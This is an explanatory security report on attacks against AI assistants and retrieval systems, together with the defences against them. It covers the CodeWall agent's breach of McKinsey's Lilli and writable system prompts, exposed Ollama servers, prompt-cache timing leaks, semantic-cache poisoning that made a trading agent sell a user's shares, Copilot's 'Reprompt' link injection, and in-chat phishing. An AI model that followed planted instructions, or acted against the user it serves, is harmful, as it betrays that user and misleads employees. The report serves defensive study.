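The attacker was CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that CodeWall's AI agent started on 28 February with only a domain name. The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses where a program accepts particular kinds of request, and 22 of them worked without a login.

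One of the 22 endpoints saved users' searches to a database. It received them as JSON, in which each value has a field name, such as "city" for "Lisbon". McKinsey's programmers had used placeholders for the values, the standard protection against SQL injection, but their software pasted the field names directly into the SQL command. Database error messages repeated the field names, which revealed the flaw, and after 15 attempts the agent received real data. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the whole attack took two hours and $20 worth of tokens.

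CodeWall lists what the agent could reach:

| Material | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chat messages, stored as plain text | 46.5 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| Custom AI assistants | 384,000 |
| Passages for retrieval, with their storage locations | 3.68 million |
| Model configurations, including system prompts | 95 |

By combining the injection with a second flaw, the agent could also read individual employees' search histories.

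CodeWall told McKinsey on 1 March. By the next day, McKinsey had closed the open endpoints and removed the documentation from public view. CodeWall published its account on 9 March. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), published on 11 March, says that an investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey also maintains that the files themselves stayed secure even though their names were visible, according to CyberMaterial's *McKinsey fixes AI system after hack*.

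The two accounts can both be true. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, points out that CodeWall doesn't clearly distinguish between what its agent could have reached, what it opened and what it copied. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof, and its totals may be row counts from the database. McKinsey's statement covers client information but doesn't mention employees' accounts, their search histories or the system prompts.

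CodeWall had a commercial reason to make the breach sound large, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes the hack as a calling card for CodeWall's product. But Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had read and amended the article before publication. If so, gross exaggeration seems less likely, though McKinsey may not have confirmed every figure.

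### From reading data to controlling answers

Rajat Rai, a security director at the sports company Dream11, told The Stack that this "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core". Kiledjian agrees, calling it a conventional application security failure on a platform that happens to run AI. They are right about how the agent got in, since no one tricked a model and the same mistake would have exposed a hotel booking site's database just as easily.

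Lilli's behaviour depended partly on system prompts, the developer's standing instructions, and the injection could write to the database that held them. One SQL command could have rewritten these prompts, whereas changing how most software behaves means changing its code, which other programmers usually review and test first.

A planted passage has to outrank genuine ones for each question, whereas a system prompt goes into the context every time. Model makers also train their models to give the system prompt priority. Lilli handles 500,000 prompts a month. An attacker could have told Lilli to play down a certain kind of financial risk, or to work confidential details into drafts that consultants might send outside the firm. The attacker could also have removed any instruction to ignore commands in documents, which would have made later prompt injections easier.

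Write access to the passages would have given an attacker finer control. CodeWall claims write access to the whole production database but describes the 3.68 million passages only as readable, so it is unclear whether the agent could have changed them. If a database stores each text beside its embedding, an attacker with write access can change one number in the text and leave the embedding unchanged. The retriever still finds the passage for the same questions, and the assistant cites the genuine document as its source, so an employee would notice the change only by opening that document.

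CodeWall also claims that a changed prompt leaves no trace in the logs. Kiledjian considers this too absolute, because some companies record every change to a database or keep earlier versions of their prompts. But those records only help if someone checks them, and people have no obvious reason to check when the advice gets only slightly worse.

Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) compares Lilli with a case at the American retailer Sears. A researcher found three databases with no password protection, containing 3.7 million transcripts from Sears' AI chat and voice agents and 1.4 million audio recordings. The records included names, home addresses and repair details, which a fraudster could use to pose as the repair service. This was a serious breach of confidentiality, but Wharton's account mentions no system prompts in the databases, so it gives no sign that a stranger could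 have changed what the agents told customers.

### Open and unpatched model servers

Some organisations run a model on their own computers with an inference server, a program that loads the model and answers requests. Ollama, one of the most popular, accepts requests only from the machine it runs on by default. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and it doesn't require a password.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a search for such servers, run with the internet-scanning company Censys, that found 175,108 machines in 130 countries over 293 days. Far fewer were open at any one moment. About 36% of the machines appeared only once in the scans, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) reports that a single search in April 2026 found about 25,000. The problem extends beyond Ollama. *Unveiling the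 Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) counted 320,102 public services across 15 kinds of server software.

The simplest attack on an open server is to use its computing time. A stranger can have it write thousands of phishing emails while the owner pays for the electricity, and no provider monitors the requests.

SentinelLABS also warns about access to internal data. Some servers offered both a chat model and an embedding model, which suggests a retrieval system, and an attacker might ask such a system to summarise the project roadmap. This works only if the attacker can also reach the software that does the searching, because an inference server usually holds no document collection of its own. The finding that over 48% of the machines advertised tool use also needs caution, because the label shows that a model can request tools, but probably not that anyone has connected it to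 real ones.

A software flaw can expose documents to an attacker who can reach only the inference server. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (May 2026) disclosed one in Ollama, rated 9.1 out of 10 for severity. A model file records how much data it contains. If the recorded size in an attacker's file was too large, Ollama read past the end of the data into neighbouring memory and saved the contents in a new model, which the attacker could then obtain.

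*CVE-2026-7482 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), says the leaked memory could include access keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. The server also receives retrieved passages, so the attacker might get parts of the travel policy or of a colleague's claim without access to the data lake. Ollama 0.17.1 fixes the flaw.

Cyera writes that Ollama accepts outside connections by default, but SentinelLABS and the vulnerability record in Debian's *CVE-2026-7482* say it does not. A remote attacker therefore could not have reached a default installation on one person's laptop. A server shared by a department was more exposed, because any colleague on the same network could have used the flaw to read the others' prompts.

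### What response times reveal

Customers who share a properly secured server can still learn something about one another's prompts. Before a model writes its first word, the server processes every token of the prompt. Many prompts begin with the same long instructions, so servers cache the results of this work and reuse them for later prompts, up to the first token that differs. The reply starts sooner when the beginning of the prompt is cached, so if customers share the cache, a fast start suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

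Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent a prompt with the same first 95%. Nobody else could plausibly have sent those letters, so a consistently faster reply meant that the accounts shared a cache. Seven providers shared caches between accounts, including OpenAI for one of its embedding models. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them, and most now keep a separate cache for each customer.

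That separation can fail when a middleman stands between the customer and the provider. OpenRouter is a gateway that gives its users access to many providers through one account. For Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, the question was whether providers could still tell OpenRouter's users apart. He ran 250 pairs of measurements for each arrangement in late 2025, again with random letters, and also checked whether the replies reported how many tokens came from the cache. These are his results for two users with different accounts:

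| Provider | Contacted directly | Through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter, each user with their own provider key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Cached text reported for 100% of requests | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Replies measurably faster | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Cached text reported for 4.8% of requests | No sharing found |

OpenRouter sent its users' requests under its own credentials, so each provider saw them all as a single customer. With Groq, the attacker wouldn't have needed to time the replies, because they showed how much of the prompt was already in the cache. Fahey tested one model per provider, and OpenRouter may have changed its setup since.

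Some researchers have proposed keeping one shared cache and delaying the fast replies so that they look slow. Sun and Xiao (2026) showed in *Where the Savings Go* that this isn't enough, because when the server skips cached work, every request queued behind it also finishes earlier. An attacker can therefore ignore the reply to his test prompt and time a few tiny requests that he sent just after it.

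The experiment used one server running the popular program vLLM and replayed a record of real traffic at up to half the server's capacity. A single test prompt was enough to tell whether a text of at least 256 tokens was in the cache, with an "advantage" of 0.98 or more. Advantage is the rate of correct alarms minus the rate of false ones, so 99% correct and 1% false would give 0.98. The method needs a short moment when no other customer's request arrives, and it checks only the server that receives the test prompt. Giving each account its own cache stops the attack completely, unless different people share an account.

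All of these tests check a guess the attacker already has. Recovering an unknown prompt is much harder, because the attacker has to find it token by token, and each attempt adds the attacker's own text to the cache. Gu and colleagues could not do this in practice, but thought it might be easier if the attacker knew the prompt's template and had to find only a few private fields. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) later reported that a language model guessing the missing fields could recover secrets from up to 52.5% of the prompts that contained any.

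A retrieval system's contexts are comparatively hard to guess. To test whether an employee had asked about a particular claim, the attacker would have to reproduce the developer's instructions and all the retrieved passages that precede the question, in the right order. The instructions are an easier target because every prompt begins with the same ones.

### A cache that returns the wrong answer

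Other caches store finished answers. If one employee asks how to claim travel costs and another asks the same thing in different words, the software can return the first answer without calling the model. It compares the embeddings of the two questions, as a retriever does, and reuses the answer if their similarity reaches a set threshold, such as 0.95.

Such a cache, called a semantic cache, can go wrong without any attacker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, give a lower limit for how often this happens:

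$$\Pr[\text{wrong} \mid \text{reused}] \ge 1 - \frac{\Pr[\text{answer fits}]}{h}$$

Here $h$ is the share of questions for which the cache returns a particular answer. If that answer is correct for 3% of all questions but the cache returns it for 4%, it is wrong for at least a quarter of the questions that receive it.

An attacker can cause such mistakes on purpose. He sends the assistant a request that leads the model to write the answer he wants, and adds words that move the request's embedding close to that of a question he expects a victim to ask. The cache stores the answer. When the victim asks the question, the software matches it to the attacker's request and returns the stored answer without passing the question to the model.

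Zhang and colleagues tested this with 50 ordinary questions and a collection of 4,185 malicious instructions. Their program searched for the added words, much as Chang and colleagues searched for openings that get text retrieved. The cache returned the planted entry for 86.9% of the questions, and 81.1% of the answers contained what the attacker wanted. Caching services from Amazon and Microsoft returned the planted entry 78% to 88% of the time. When the attacker prepared the words with a different embedding model from the cache's, the rate fell to between 50% and 87%.

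The researchers also built a trading agent that reused stored answers, including the actions in them. The attacker planted an entry containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another user asked a harmless question about market news, the agent sold shares from that user's account.

This attack requires a cache that the attacker and victim share, but no write access to the document collection. Deleting suspicious documents wouldn't stop it, though the planted answer lasts only until its cache entry expires. A popular question probably already has a genuine answer in the cache, which may match more closely. The experiment doesn't show how often that would protect the victim.

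Separate caches for each user prevent the attack, but they save less money because fewer questions match. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that lets users keep sharing a cache. When a question matches, a small model writes the first 20 or so tokens of a fresh answer, and the software reuses the stored answer only if it begins with a similar meaning. In the paper's example, a user asks about medicine for a child under 16, for whom aspirin can be dangerous. A stored answer that recommends aspirin would begin differently from a sound one and fail the check. In the paper's tests, the check reduced successful attacks to almost none and kept over 90% of the legitimate matches. The check offers less protection against an answer that starts correctly and turns harmful later.

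### Requests that waste time and money

Caches exist because model calls are expensive, and an attacker can exploit that expense directly by sending many questions. A web server can deliver a page for a tiny fraction of a cent, but a model has to process every token it reads or writes. Suppose the travel assistant puts 10,000 tokens into the context for each question and its provider charges $2 per million. Each question then costs the company two cents in input alone, so a program that asked one question per second would cost it $1,728 a day.

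Agents make this worse because one question can lead to many model calls. If the context starts with $c$ tokens and each tool result adds $d$ more, an agent that reads everything again at every step processes this many tokens over $n$ calls:

$$T = nc + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,d$$

With $c$ = 10,000, $d$ = 2,000 and $n$ = 50, the total is 2.95 million tokens, or $5.90 for a single question. Caching would reduce the cost, since Fahey notes that OpenAI charges 90% less for cached input to its GPT-5 models. Limiting the number of questions per user doesn't prevent this waste, because a single request can set off endless side investigations, as Wang and colleagues found with data agents.

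The attacker may also want to slow the service down for others. On the graphics card that Sun and Xiao used, vLLM processed up to 2,048 prompt tokens at a time, which took about 0.15 seconds. A prompt of 20,000 tokens would occupy the server for roughly 1.5 seconds. Because vLLM admitted requests in order of arrival, if someone sent forty different prompts of that length at once, an employee's short question behind them would wait about a minute.

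An attacker can also run jobs at the victim's expense. The Hacker News reported in January that a malicious MCP server can do this through a feature that lets servers request text from the user's model, draining the user's quota. The same report describes a flaw involving Cursor and Amazon's Bedrock service that could let non-administrators change spending limits. An attacker who raised the limit first could run up a large bill before anyone received a warning.

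### A link that asks the question

Many assistants accept a question as part of a web address, so a link on a help page can open the chat window with a suitable question already filled in. An attacker can also write such a link and choose the question it contains.

Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. A link to the genuine Copilot website contained the attacker's instructions. When the victim clicked it, Copilot carried out the instructions as if the victim had typed them, using the victim's logged-in account.

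The first instructions directed Copilot to contact the attacker's server and follow whatever instructions came back. The server could then base each new request on Copilot's previous answer. In the demonstration, it requested the victim's username, location and a summary of the last conversation. The exchange continued after the victim closed the chat. Inspecting the link afterwards would not reveal what had been taken, because the later requests came from the attacker's server.

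TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw in January 2026. Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies. SearchLeak, which Varonis disclosed in June, began with the same kind of link but reached company data.

Varonis stresses that Reprompt, unlike EchoLeak, needed no question from the victim and no connected applications. But it did need a click, and it could only reach information available to a consumer's assistant.

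Reprompt combines features of direct and indirect prompt injection. The text arrives in the user's own turn, as in a direct injection, but the user is the victim and may never have read it. Training a model to distrust instructions in documents and obey the user doesn't help, because the attacker's words arrive with the user's authority. The application could help by filling in the prompt and waiting for the user to press Enter, although some users would press it without reading a long prompt.

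### Phishing inside the chat window

An attacker who controls part of an answer can also try to deceive the person reading it. A phishing email has to get past a spam filter and then persuade its reader that it comes from someone they trust. A false answer in the company's own assistant avoids both obstacles, because the employee has logged in to the assistant, asked it a question and is waiting for instructions.

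Suppose an employee asks the assistant how to submit his travel claim, and a hotel brochure planted by an attacker changes the answer. The assistant explains the thirty-day deadline correctly but adds that he must first confirm his bank details, with a link labelled "Expense portal". Markdown lets a link's text differ from its address. If he clicks, he reaches a copy of the portal on the attacker's website. The browser shows the attacker's address, so a careful employee may still notice.

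Some applications turn certain code in an answer into buttons, input fields or a whole login screen, which lets an attacker put a pop-up or form inside the chat window. The hidden text that PromptArmor gave to the legal assistant Vincent worked this way. The browser's address bar still shows the genuine site, so a user who checks the address before entering a password will see nothing wrong, but the form can send the password to the attacker's server.

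The text behind such a message can come from anywhere an attacker can write. Tenable got its phishing link into Google's cloud assistant through a log entry. An attacker with write access to system prompts like Lilli's could have put a link into the answers of thousands of employees without planting any documents. A semantic cache could return the same false login notice to everyone who asks a similar question.

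The attacker can also tailor the message to the victim, because the model already has the context. The message can mention the employee's trip to Lisbon and the amount of his claim, details that a stranger's email would usually lack. The attacker doesn't need to know these details, since his instructions can tell the model to fill them in. If the employee types the password into the form, the attacker also doesn't need a hidden way to send data out, such as an image address.

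Neither PromptArmor's nor Tenable's demonstration measured how many people would have entered a password or followed the link. The trust that makes an assistant useful probably makes such messages more persuasive than email, but testing this would require showing both to real users.

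## Which defences work on the data and the retriever?

A false refund link in the chat window may begin as one email in the data lake, so the earliest place to stop it is where the email comes in. Xu and colleagues count 42 papers on attacks that start before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers act at that stage. Of the rest, 12 act during retrieval, 21 act after it, and 19 deal with access and confidentiality. Two of the four early defences record where stored text came from, and the other two trace a bad answer to its source after someone has received it.

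The gap may be smaller in practice, because a company can restrict who edits a folder without any new research.

### Checking what enters the collection

The simplest admission rule limits which sources the system can use for which questions. The company could answer policy questions only from the folder that finance staff control, and search the travel mailbox only for bookings. The hotel brochure then can't affect an answer about reimbursement. The rule works only if someone knows which sources are authoritative and keeps the list current. It also reduces coverage, since old help-desk tickets often explain problems that the policy doesn't mention. It doesn't protect against a thief who has a finance employee's password.

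A softer rule keeps every source but gives some more weight than others. Tran and colleagues describe RAGRank, which includes a source's authority in the retrieval score. Suppose the software multiplies each similarity score by a trust weight, 1 for finance documents and 0.7 for outside email. A brochure from an outside email that scores 0.96 drops to 0.67, below a finance policy passage at 0.91. But if no trusted document covers the question, the brochure still ranks first.

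Ingestion software can also discard text that a human reader couldn't see. This removes white-on-white commands but leaves any instruction written in plain view.

Digital signatures give stronger evidence of origin. The finance department's software uses a secret key to compute a signature from the policy's text, and the ingestion software checks it with a matching public key. If anyone changes a single character of the text, the check fails. Xu and colleagues list Proof-Carrying Answers, which extends cryptographic proof of origin along the path from the evidence to the answer. Such a check could reveal that an intruder has edited a stored passage without changing its embedding.

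A signature proves who approved a text, but not that the text is true. If a finance employee copies the wrong deadline into the policy, the signature will still be valid. The company also has to protect the signing keys, and it can't expect every hotel to sign its emails.

### Tracing a bad answer to its passages

Some planted text will get past these checks. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system for finding that text afterwards.

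The process starts when a user reports a wrong answer. The software repeats the search and shows a language model each of the K passages it finds, together with the question and the reported answer. The model judges whether the passage would lead to that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. The software removes the passages that would and searches again, until none of the K passages it finds need removing. If an attacker planted seven texts about the filing deadline and K is five, the first search might find five of them, the second might find the other two and three genuine passages, and the third might find only genuine ones.

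The researchers gathered 50 wrong answers for each combination of three attacks and three collections. The system's detection accuracy was at least 97.4%. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of genuine passages and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. Against two adaptive attacks, its accuracy stayed above 96%, and it missed at most 4.7% of planted passages. In one of these attacks, the planted passage claimed that it would lead to the correct answer, and in the other it contained the correct answer.

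The method depends on someone noticing and reporting the wrong answer. It also can't trace attacks that cause random errors, because it needs one particular answer to look for. Since the model is designed not to check whether the reported answer is true, a malicious user could probably report a correct answer and get the genuine policy flagged, so a person should look at the flagged passages before deleting them.

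Some wrong answers come from the model's own training. To recognise these, Zhang and colleagues ask the question again after the removal. If the model gives the same wrong answer, they conclude that no attack caused it.

### Deleting a source and everything made from it

Deleting the hotel's email leaves its passages and embeddings in the index, where the retriever can still find them. To delete these too, the software must have stored the source's identifier with everything it made from that source. The company first blocks the source so that the next synchronisation doesn't copy it back in. The software then deletes every passage and embedding with that identifier.

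An edited document needs the same treatment. If someone corrects the deadline on the wiki, the software should split and embed the whole page again, because a change in length can move text from one passage to the next. Otherwise the index may contain both the old deadline and the new one.

Cached answers are harder to find. The company can't tell which page an answer giving the deadline as ninety days came from unless the software recorded which passages were in the context. Without that record, it has to empty the whole cache and pay for fresh answers until the cache fills up again. Notes in an assistant's memory are hard to trace for the same reason. To test the index directly after the clean-up, an engineer can repeat the original question and inspect the retrieved passages.

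### Filters for odd wording

The openings optimised to get planted texts retrieved are jumbles of words, so a filter can measure each passage's perplexity and drop those that are unusually hard to predict. Chang and colleagues confirmed that their planted texts had higher perplexity than genuine documents. But when they repeated the malicious text several times within one document, the perplexity fell below that of genuine documents, because repetition is easy to predict, and the attack still worked.

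In tests, rewording the user's question before the search reduced retrieval of the planted text by less than 10% on most collections, and retrieval recovered fully once the attacker optimised the text for several wordings at once. Hiding random words of each document from the embedding model also had little effect, because a few remaining words were often enough for the planted text to be retrieved.

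False stories written by a language model can pass perplexity filters without such tricks. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustRAG* that the perplexity of planted and genuine texts overlapped considerably. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, perplexity filters missed every PoisonedRAG text. A stricter threshold can be worse than no filter. In one test on HotpotQA, it caught all the planted texts but flagged about 80% of the genuine passages.

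According to Tran and colleagues, RAGuard retrieves more candidate passages than usual and flags abnormal ones using perplexity and similarity tests. The larger set gives the system genuine passages to use instead, but a fluent malicious passage that resembles its neighbours may still pass both tests.

### Clusters and contradictions

An attacker who plants several texts for the same question often produces near-copies. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) points to their similar phrasing and shared templates, which place their embeddings close together. TrustRAG therefore sorts the retrieved passages into two groups by their embeddings and removes a group whose members are suspiciously alike. It also compares the wording within a group to avoid discarding genuine passages grouped with one planted text.

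In a second stage, the model writes out information about the question from its training. It compares this with the remaining passages, discards those that conflict or are irrelevant, and selects which source to use.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B and PoisonedRAG texts. They also tested RobustRAG, which combines answers from separate passages. The table shows how often the attack succeeded:

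| Share of planted passages | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, clustering only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 40% | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 75% | 19% | 1% |
| 100% | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering does worst in the first row, where the attacker planted only one text per question. A single text has no near-copies, so the defence relies mostly on its second stage.

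In the last row, where the results contained no genuine passage, TrustRAG still answered 83% of the questions correctly, so its second stage must have relied on the model's memory. The same model answered 70% correctly with no retrieval. A company's filing deadline isn't in any public model's memory, so the travel assistant would have nothing to compare a false deadline with.

TrustRAG took about twice as long as an undefended system. When the planted texts varied in style and reasoning, the attack succeeded in 1% to 9% of cases with another small model. That is encouraging, though an attacker could go further and imitate the company's own documents.

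A defence can also check passages against one another. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer the question from each passage alone, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another. If passages 1, 2 and 4 give a deadline of thirty days and passages 3 and 5 give ninety, only 1, 2 and 4 go into the final context. In a tie, the software keeps the set with higher-ranked passages.

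ReliabilityRAG was tested with GPT-4o-mini on questions from Natural Questions, with ten passages per question and an injected instruction in one of them. When that passage ranked first, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 31.2% without the defence and from 66.0% to 59.6% with it. When the passage ranked last, the defended system scored 65.4%. For ten passages, the method needs eleven model calls and 45 comparisons, in which a checker looks for contradictions between answers. Its main mathematical guarantee assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are malicious and that the checker rarely makes mistakes.

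Favouring high-ranked passages suits web search, where search engine operators have spent two decades countering manipulation. In a company's vector index, a high rank only means that a passage resembles the question, and Chang and colleagues could produce that resemblance for 21 cents.

### Why fluent text gets through

Xu and colleagues conclude that these filters often rely on planted text looking abnormal, having little support or being easy to separate from the rest. A wiki page edited to say "ninety days" instead of "thirty days" has none of these traits. The page otherwise reads as it did before and has no near-copies, and if no other page mentions the deadline, nothing contradicts the new figure. An invented endorsement, like those in AuthChain, can even make a false passage look better supported than the true ones.

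They recommend judging a text more by where it came from, how it behaves across many questions, and how much it changes the answer. A text that keeps appearing for unrelated questions would be suspicious however well it reads. About half of the surveyed attack papers describe attacks that aim beyond a known question or record, but only two of the 56 defences address such attacks, and both protect confidentiality. None of the 56 mainly aims to prevent slanted answers across a whole topic.

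### Letting passages vote

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a defence that limits what a planted passage can do if it reaches the model. The model processes each passage separately.

Suppose the travel assistant retrieves ten passages, one of them planted, for a multiple-choice question about the filing deadline. The model answers once from each passage, and the most common answer wins. Of the nine genuine passages, seven lead to "thirty days" and two, which are outdated, lead to "ninety days". The planted passage adds a vote for ninety, but thirty still wins seven to three. The attacker can write anything in that passage and still gets only one vote. More generally, the correct answer is safe if its lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones.

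Votes are harder to count when the model writes freely, because "thirty days" and "within a month" may mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from the ten answers, counts each keyword once per answer and drops the rare ones. The model then answers from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again. With the paper's settings and ten usable answers, a keyword must appear in at least two of them, so a word found only in the planted passage is dropped. If only five passages produce an answer, the threshold falls to one and the attacker's word is kept. The defence is therefore weaker for questions that the company's documents barely cover.

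Xiang and colleagues measure protection by certified accuracy, the share of questions for which they can prove that the answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes:

$$\text{certified accuracy} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\ \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}(q)} M(r, a_q)$$

$Q$ is the set of test questions, and $\mathcal{R}(q)$ contains every answer the system could give to question $q$ when an attacker plants a fixed number of passages. $M$ is 1 if an answer $r$ matches the correct answer $a_q$ and 0 otherwise. A question scores 0 if any of its possible answers is wrong. The proof also covers an adaptive attacker who knows every detail of the defence, which no test of particular attacks can do.

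With one planted passage among ten, certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on the multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, and 31% to 38% on the open version. The open version is harder to certify because the attacker can get keywords near the threshold included or excluded, and the answer has to be correct for every combination. An undefended system has no certified accuracy.

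Certified accuracy is a lower limit, and the attacks the researchers tried did much less damage than it allows for. On the open questions, prompt injection succeeded 66% to 97% of the time without a defence and 5% to 15% of the time with RobustRAG. These tests used 100 questions per collection and small models from 2023.

The guarantee disappears when planted passages match or outnumber the useful ones. With five planted passages out of ten, certified accuracy was zero. Beyond that point the vote favours the attacker, as the 83% in Zhou and colleagues' table shows. Irrelevant passages don't help outvote the planted ones, so if only three of the ten retrieved passages mention the deadline, three planted ones are enough to remove the guarantee.

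Xiang and colleagues found RobustRAG to be 1.16 to 3.65 times slower than an ordinary system. Zhou and colleagues found it nearly 12 times slower, perhaps because they ran the separate calls one after another. The method also works less well when an answer needs several passages, such as a daily allowance from one document and an exception for Lisbon from another. Reading passages in groups of three helps, and in one test it recovered the seven percentage points of accuracy that RobustRAG had lost when there was no attack. But a planted passage can then corrupt its whole group, which weakens the guarantee.

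*PRA-RAG* (2026) samples several groups of three passages and combines their embeddings. In its default test, the attacker again controls only a small minority of the passages, one in eight.

According to Xu and colleagues, researchers rarely test defences against attackers who know about them. The survey lists RobustRAG and RAGShield as notable exceptions. RAGShield compares numerical claims across sources and over time, so it might detect a deadline that changes from thirty days to ninety.

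### Checking the asker's rights

Even if every document in the collection is genuine, the assistant can leak information by showing one to someone who isn't authorised to see it. Xu and colleagues list AC-RAG as a defence that checks detailed access rights to retrieved knowledge.

The permission check works best before the search. Suppose an intern asks which offices will close, and the five best passages all come from confidential board minutes. If the software retrieves those five and then removes the forbidden ones, the intern gets nothing, even though a public announcement ranked sixth. If it searches only the documents the intern may open, it finds the announcement, and the minutes never reach the model.

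For this to work, each passage must carry the current permissions of its source, and the retriever must receive the user's identity with each query. Someone who changes department may keep their old access until the company updates the permissions in the index. The company also has to apply the check to cached answers, or the intern could receive one that the assistant wrote for a director. The check can't compensate for a folder that someone has shared too widely, and it won't block a planted email that the employee is allowed to read.

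Linked records need more than one access check. For example, an employee may be allowed to open her own travel claim, which links to the record of the manager who approved it, which in turn links to his medical leave. If the software checks her rights only at the first record, the search can follow the links to the medical leave. Retrieval Pivot checks the employee's rights at every link. This requires extra lookups, and an answer may be incomplete if a forbidden record lies between two permitted ones.

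### What differential privacy buys

People with legitimate access to an assistant can still learn about individual records from its answers, as in the test for whether a clinic holds a certain patient's letter. Differential privacy limits this by adding randomness. An answering system $A$ is differentially private if, for any two collections $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of answers $S$,

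$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.65. An answer that has a 10% chance of appearing without the patient's letter has at most a 16.5% chance with it, so an employer who sees that answer learns little about whether she is a patient.

Differential privacy requires that removing any single passage barely change the assistant's answers. If only one passage contains the filing deadline, the assistant therefore can't reliably give it. Differential privacy is better suited to questions that many records help to answer, such as which problems travellers report most often.

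Repeated questions also weaken the protection. In the simplest accounting, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up, so twenty questions at 0.5 each give a total of 10. The ratio between the two probabilities can then be as high as about 22,000, which is almost no protection. DP-SynRAG, another defence in Xu and colleagues' survey, avoids this by creating a differentially private collection once, which the assistant can reuse for any number of questions without adding to $\varepsilon$. The new collection can't reliably preserve details that appeared in only one original record.

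The guarantee also applies to each record separately. If fifty emails mention the same redundancy plan, hiding the influence of any one of them doesn't hide the plan.

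## Which defences work on the model and the application around it?

Even if a company vets its sources and filters its search results, the hotel brochure may still reach the model, because the travel assistant is meant to read emails from hotels. Protection then depends on whether the model ignores the brochure's instruction and, if it doesn't, on what the surrounding software allows the model to do.

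### Training a model to rank its instructions

OpenAI researchers described the usual training method, which ranks text by its source, in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). The developer's system prompt has the most authority, the user's messages have less, and text from tools, such as search results, has the least. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones.

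The model learns this from two kinds of examples. For instructions that fit together, the researchers split a request such as "write a short poem in Spanish" into parts, placed them at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that conflict, they hid a command in low-ranked text and trained the model to answer as if the command were absent. With the travel assistant, the context might contain the brochure's instruction, and the desired answer would explain only the expense form.

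The trained model also resisted kinds of attack that were missing from its training, but it refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

Developers now use other models to produce the attacks for this training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents an automated attacker that learns through self-play. The attacker earns rewards for finding injections that work. OpenAI uses these injections to make its models more robust, and the attacker then has to find new ones. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already reached the ceiling of commonly used tests.

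Application developers can make the source of a text easier to recognise. Anthropic advises them to put pasted text between tags that contain a random identifier (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5*). If the tag were predictable, an attacker could include the closing tag in his text, and everything after it would appear to come from the user. Anthropic describes this as only one layer of protection. That caution seems justified, because Choi and colleagues found that models often accept forged delimiters that are only approximately right.

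### What current models withstand

The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark for indirect prompt injection that covers models from several companies. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results that Anthropic published in July. They give the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
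|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic chose to publish a comparison in which its own models did best, but an outside firm designed the test. Gray Swan also ran a large public competition in attacking agents this way, and the report on it (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Developers therefore know this style of attack well and can prepare for it, so a model may do worse against unfamiliar attacks.

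Opus 5.5 followed in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. The launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, simply calls the model more resistant than Opus 5.

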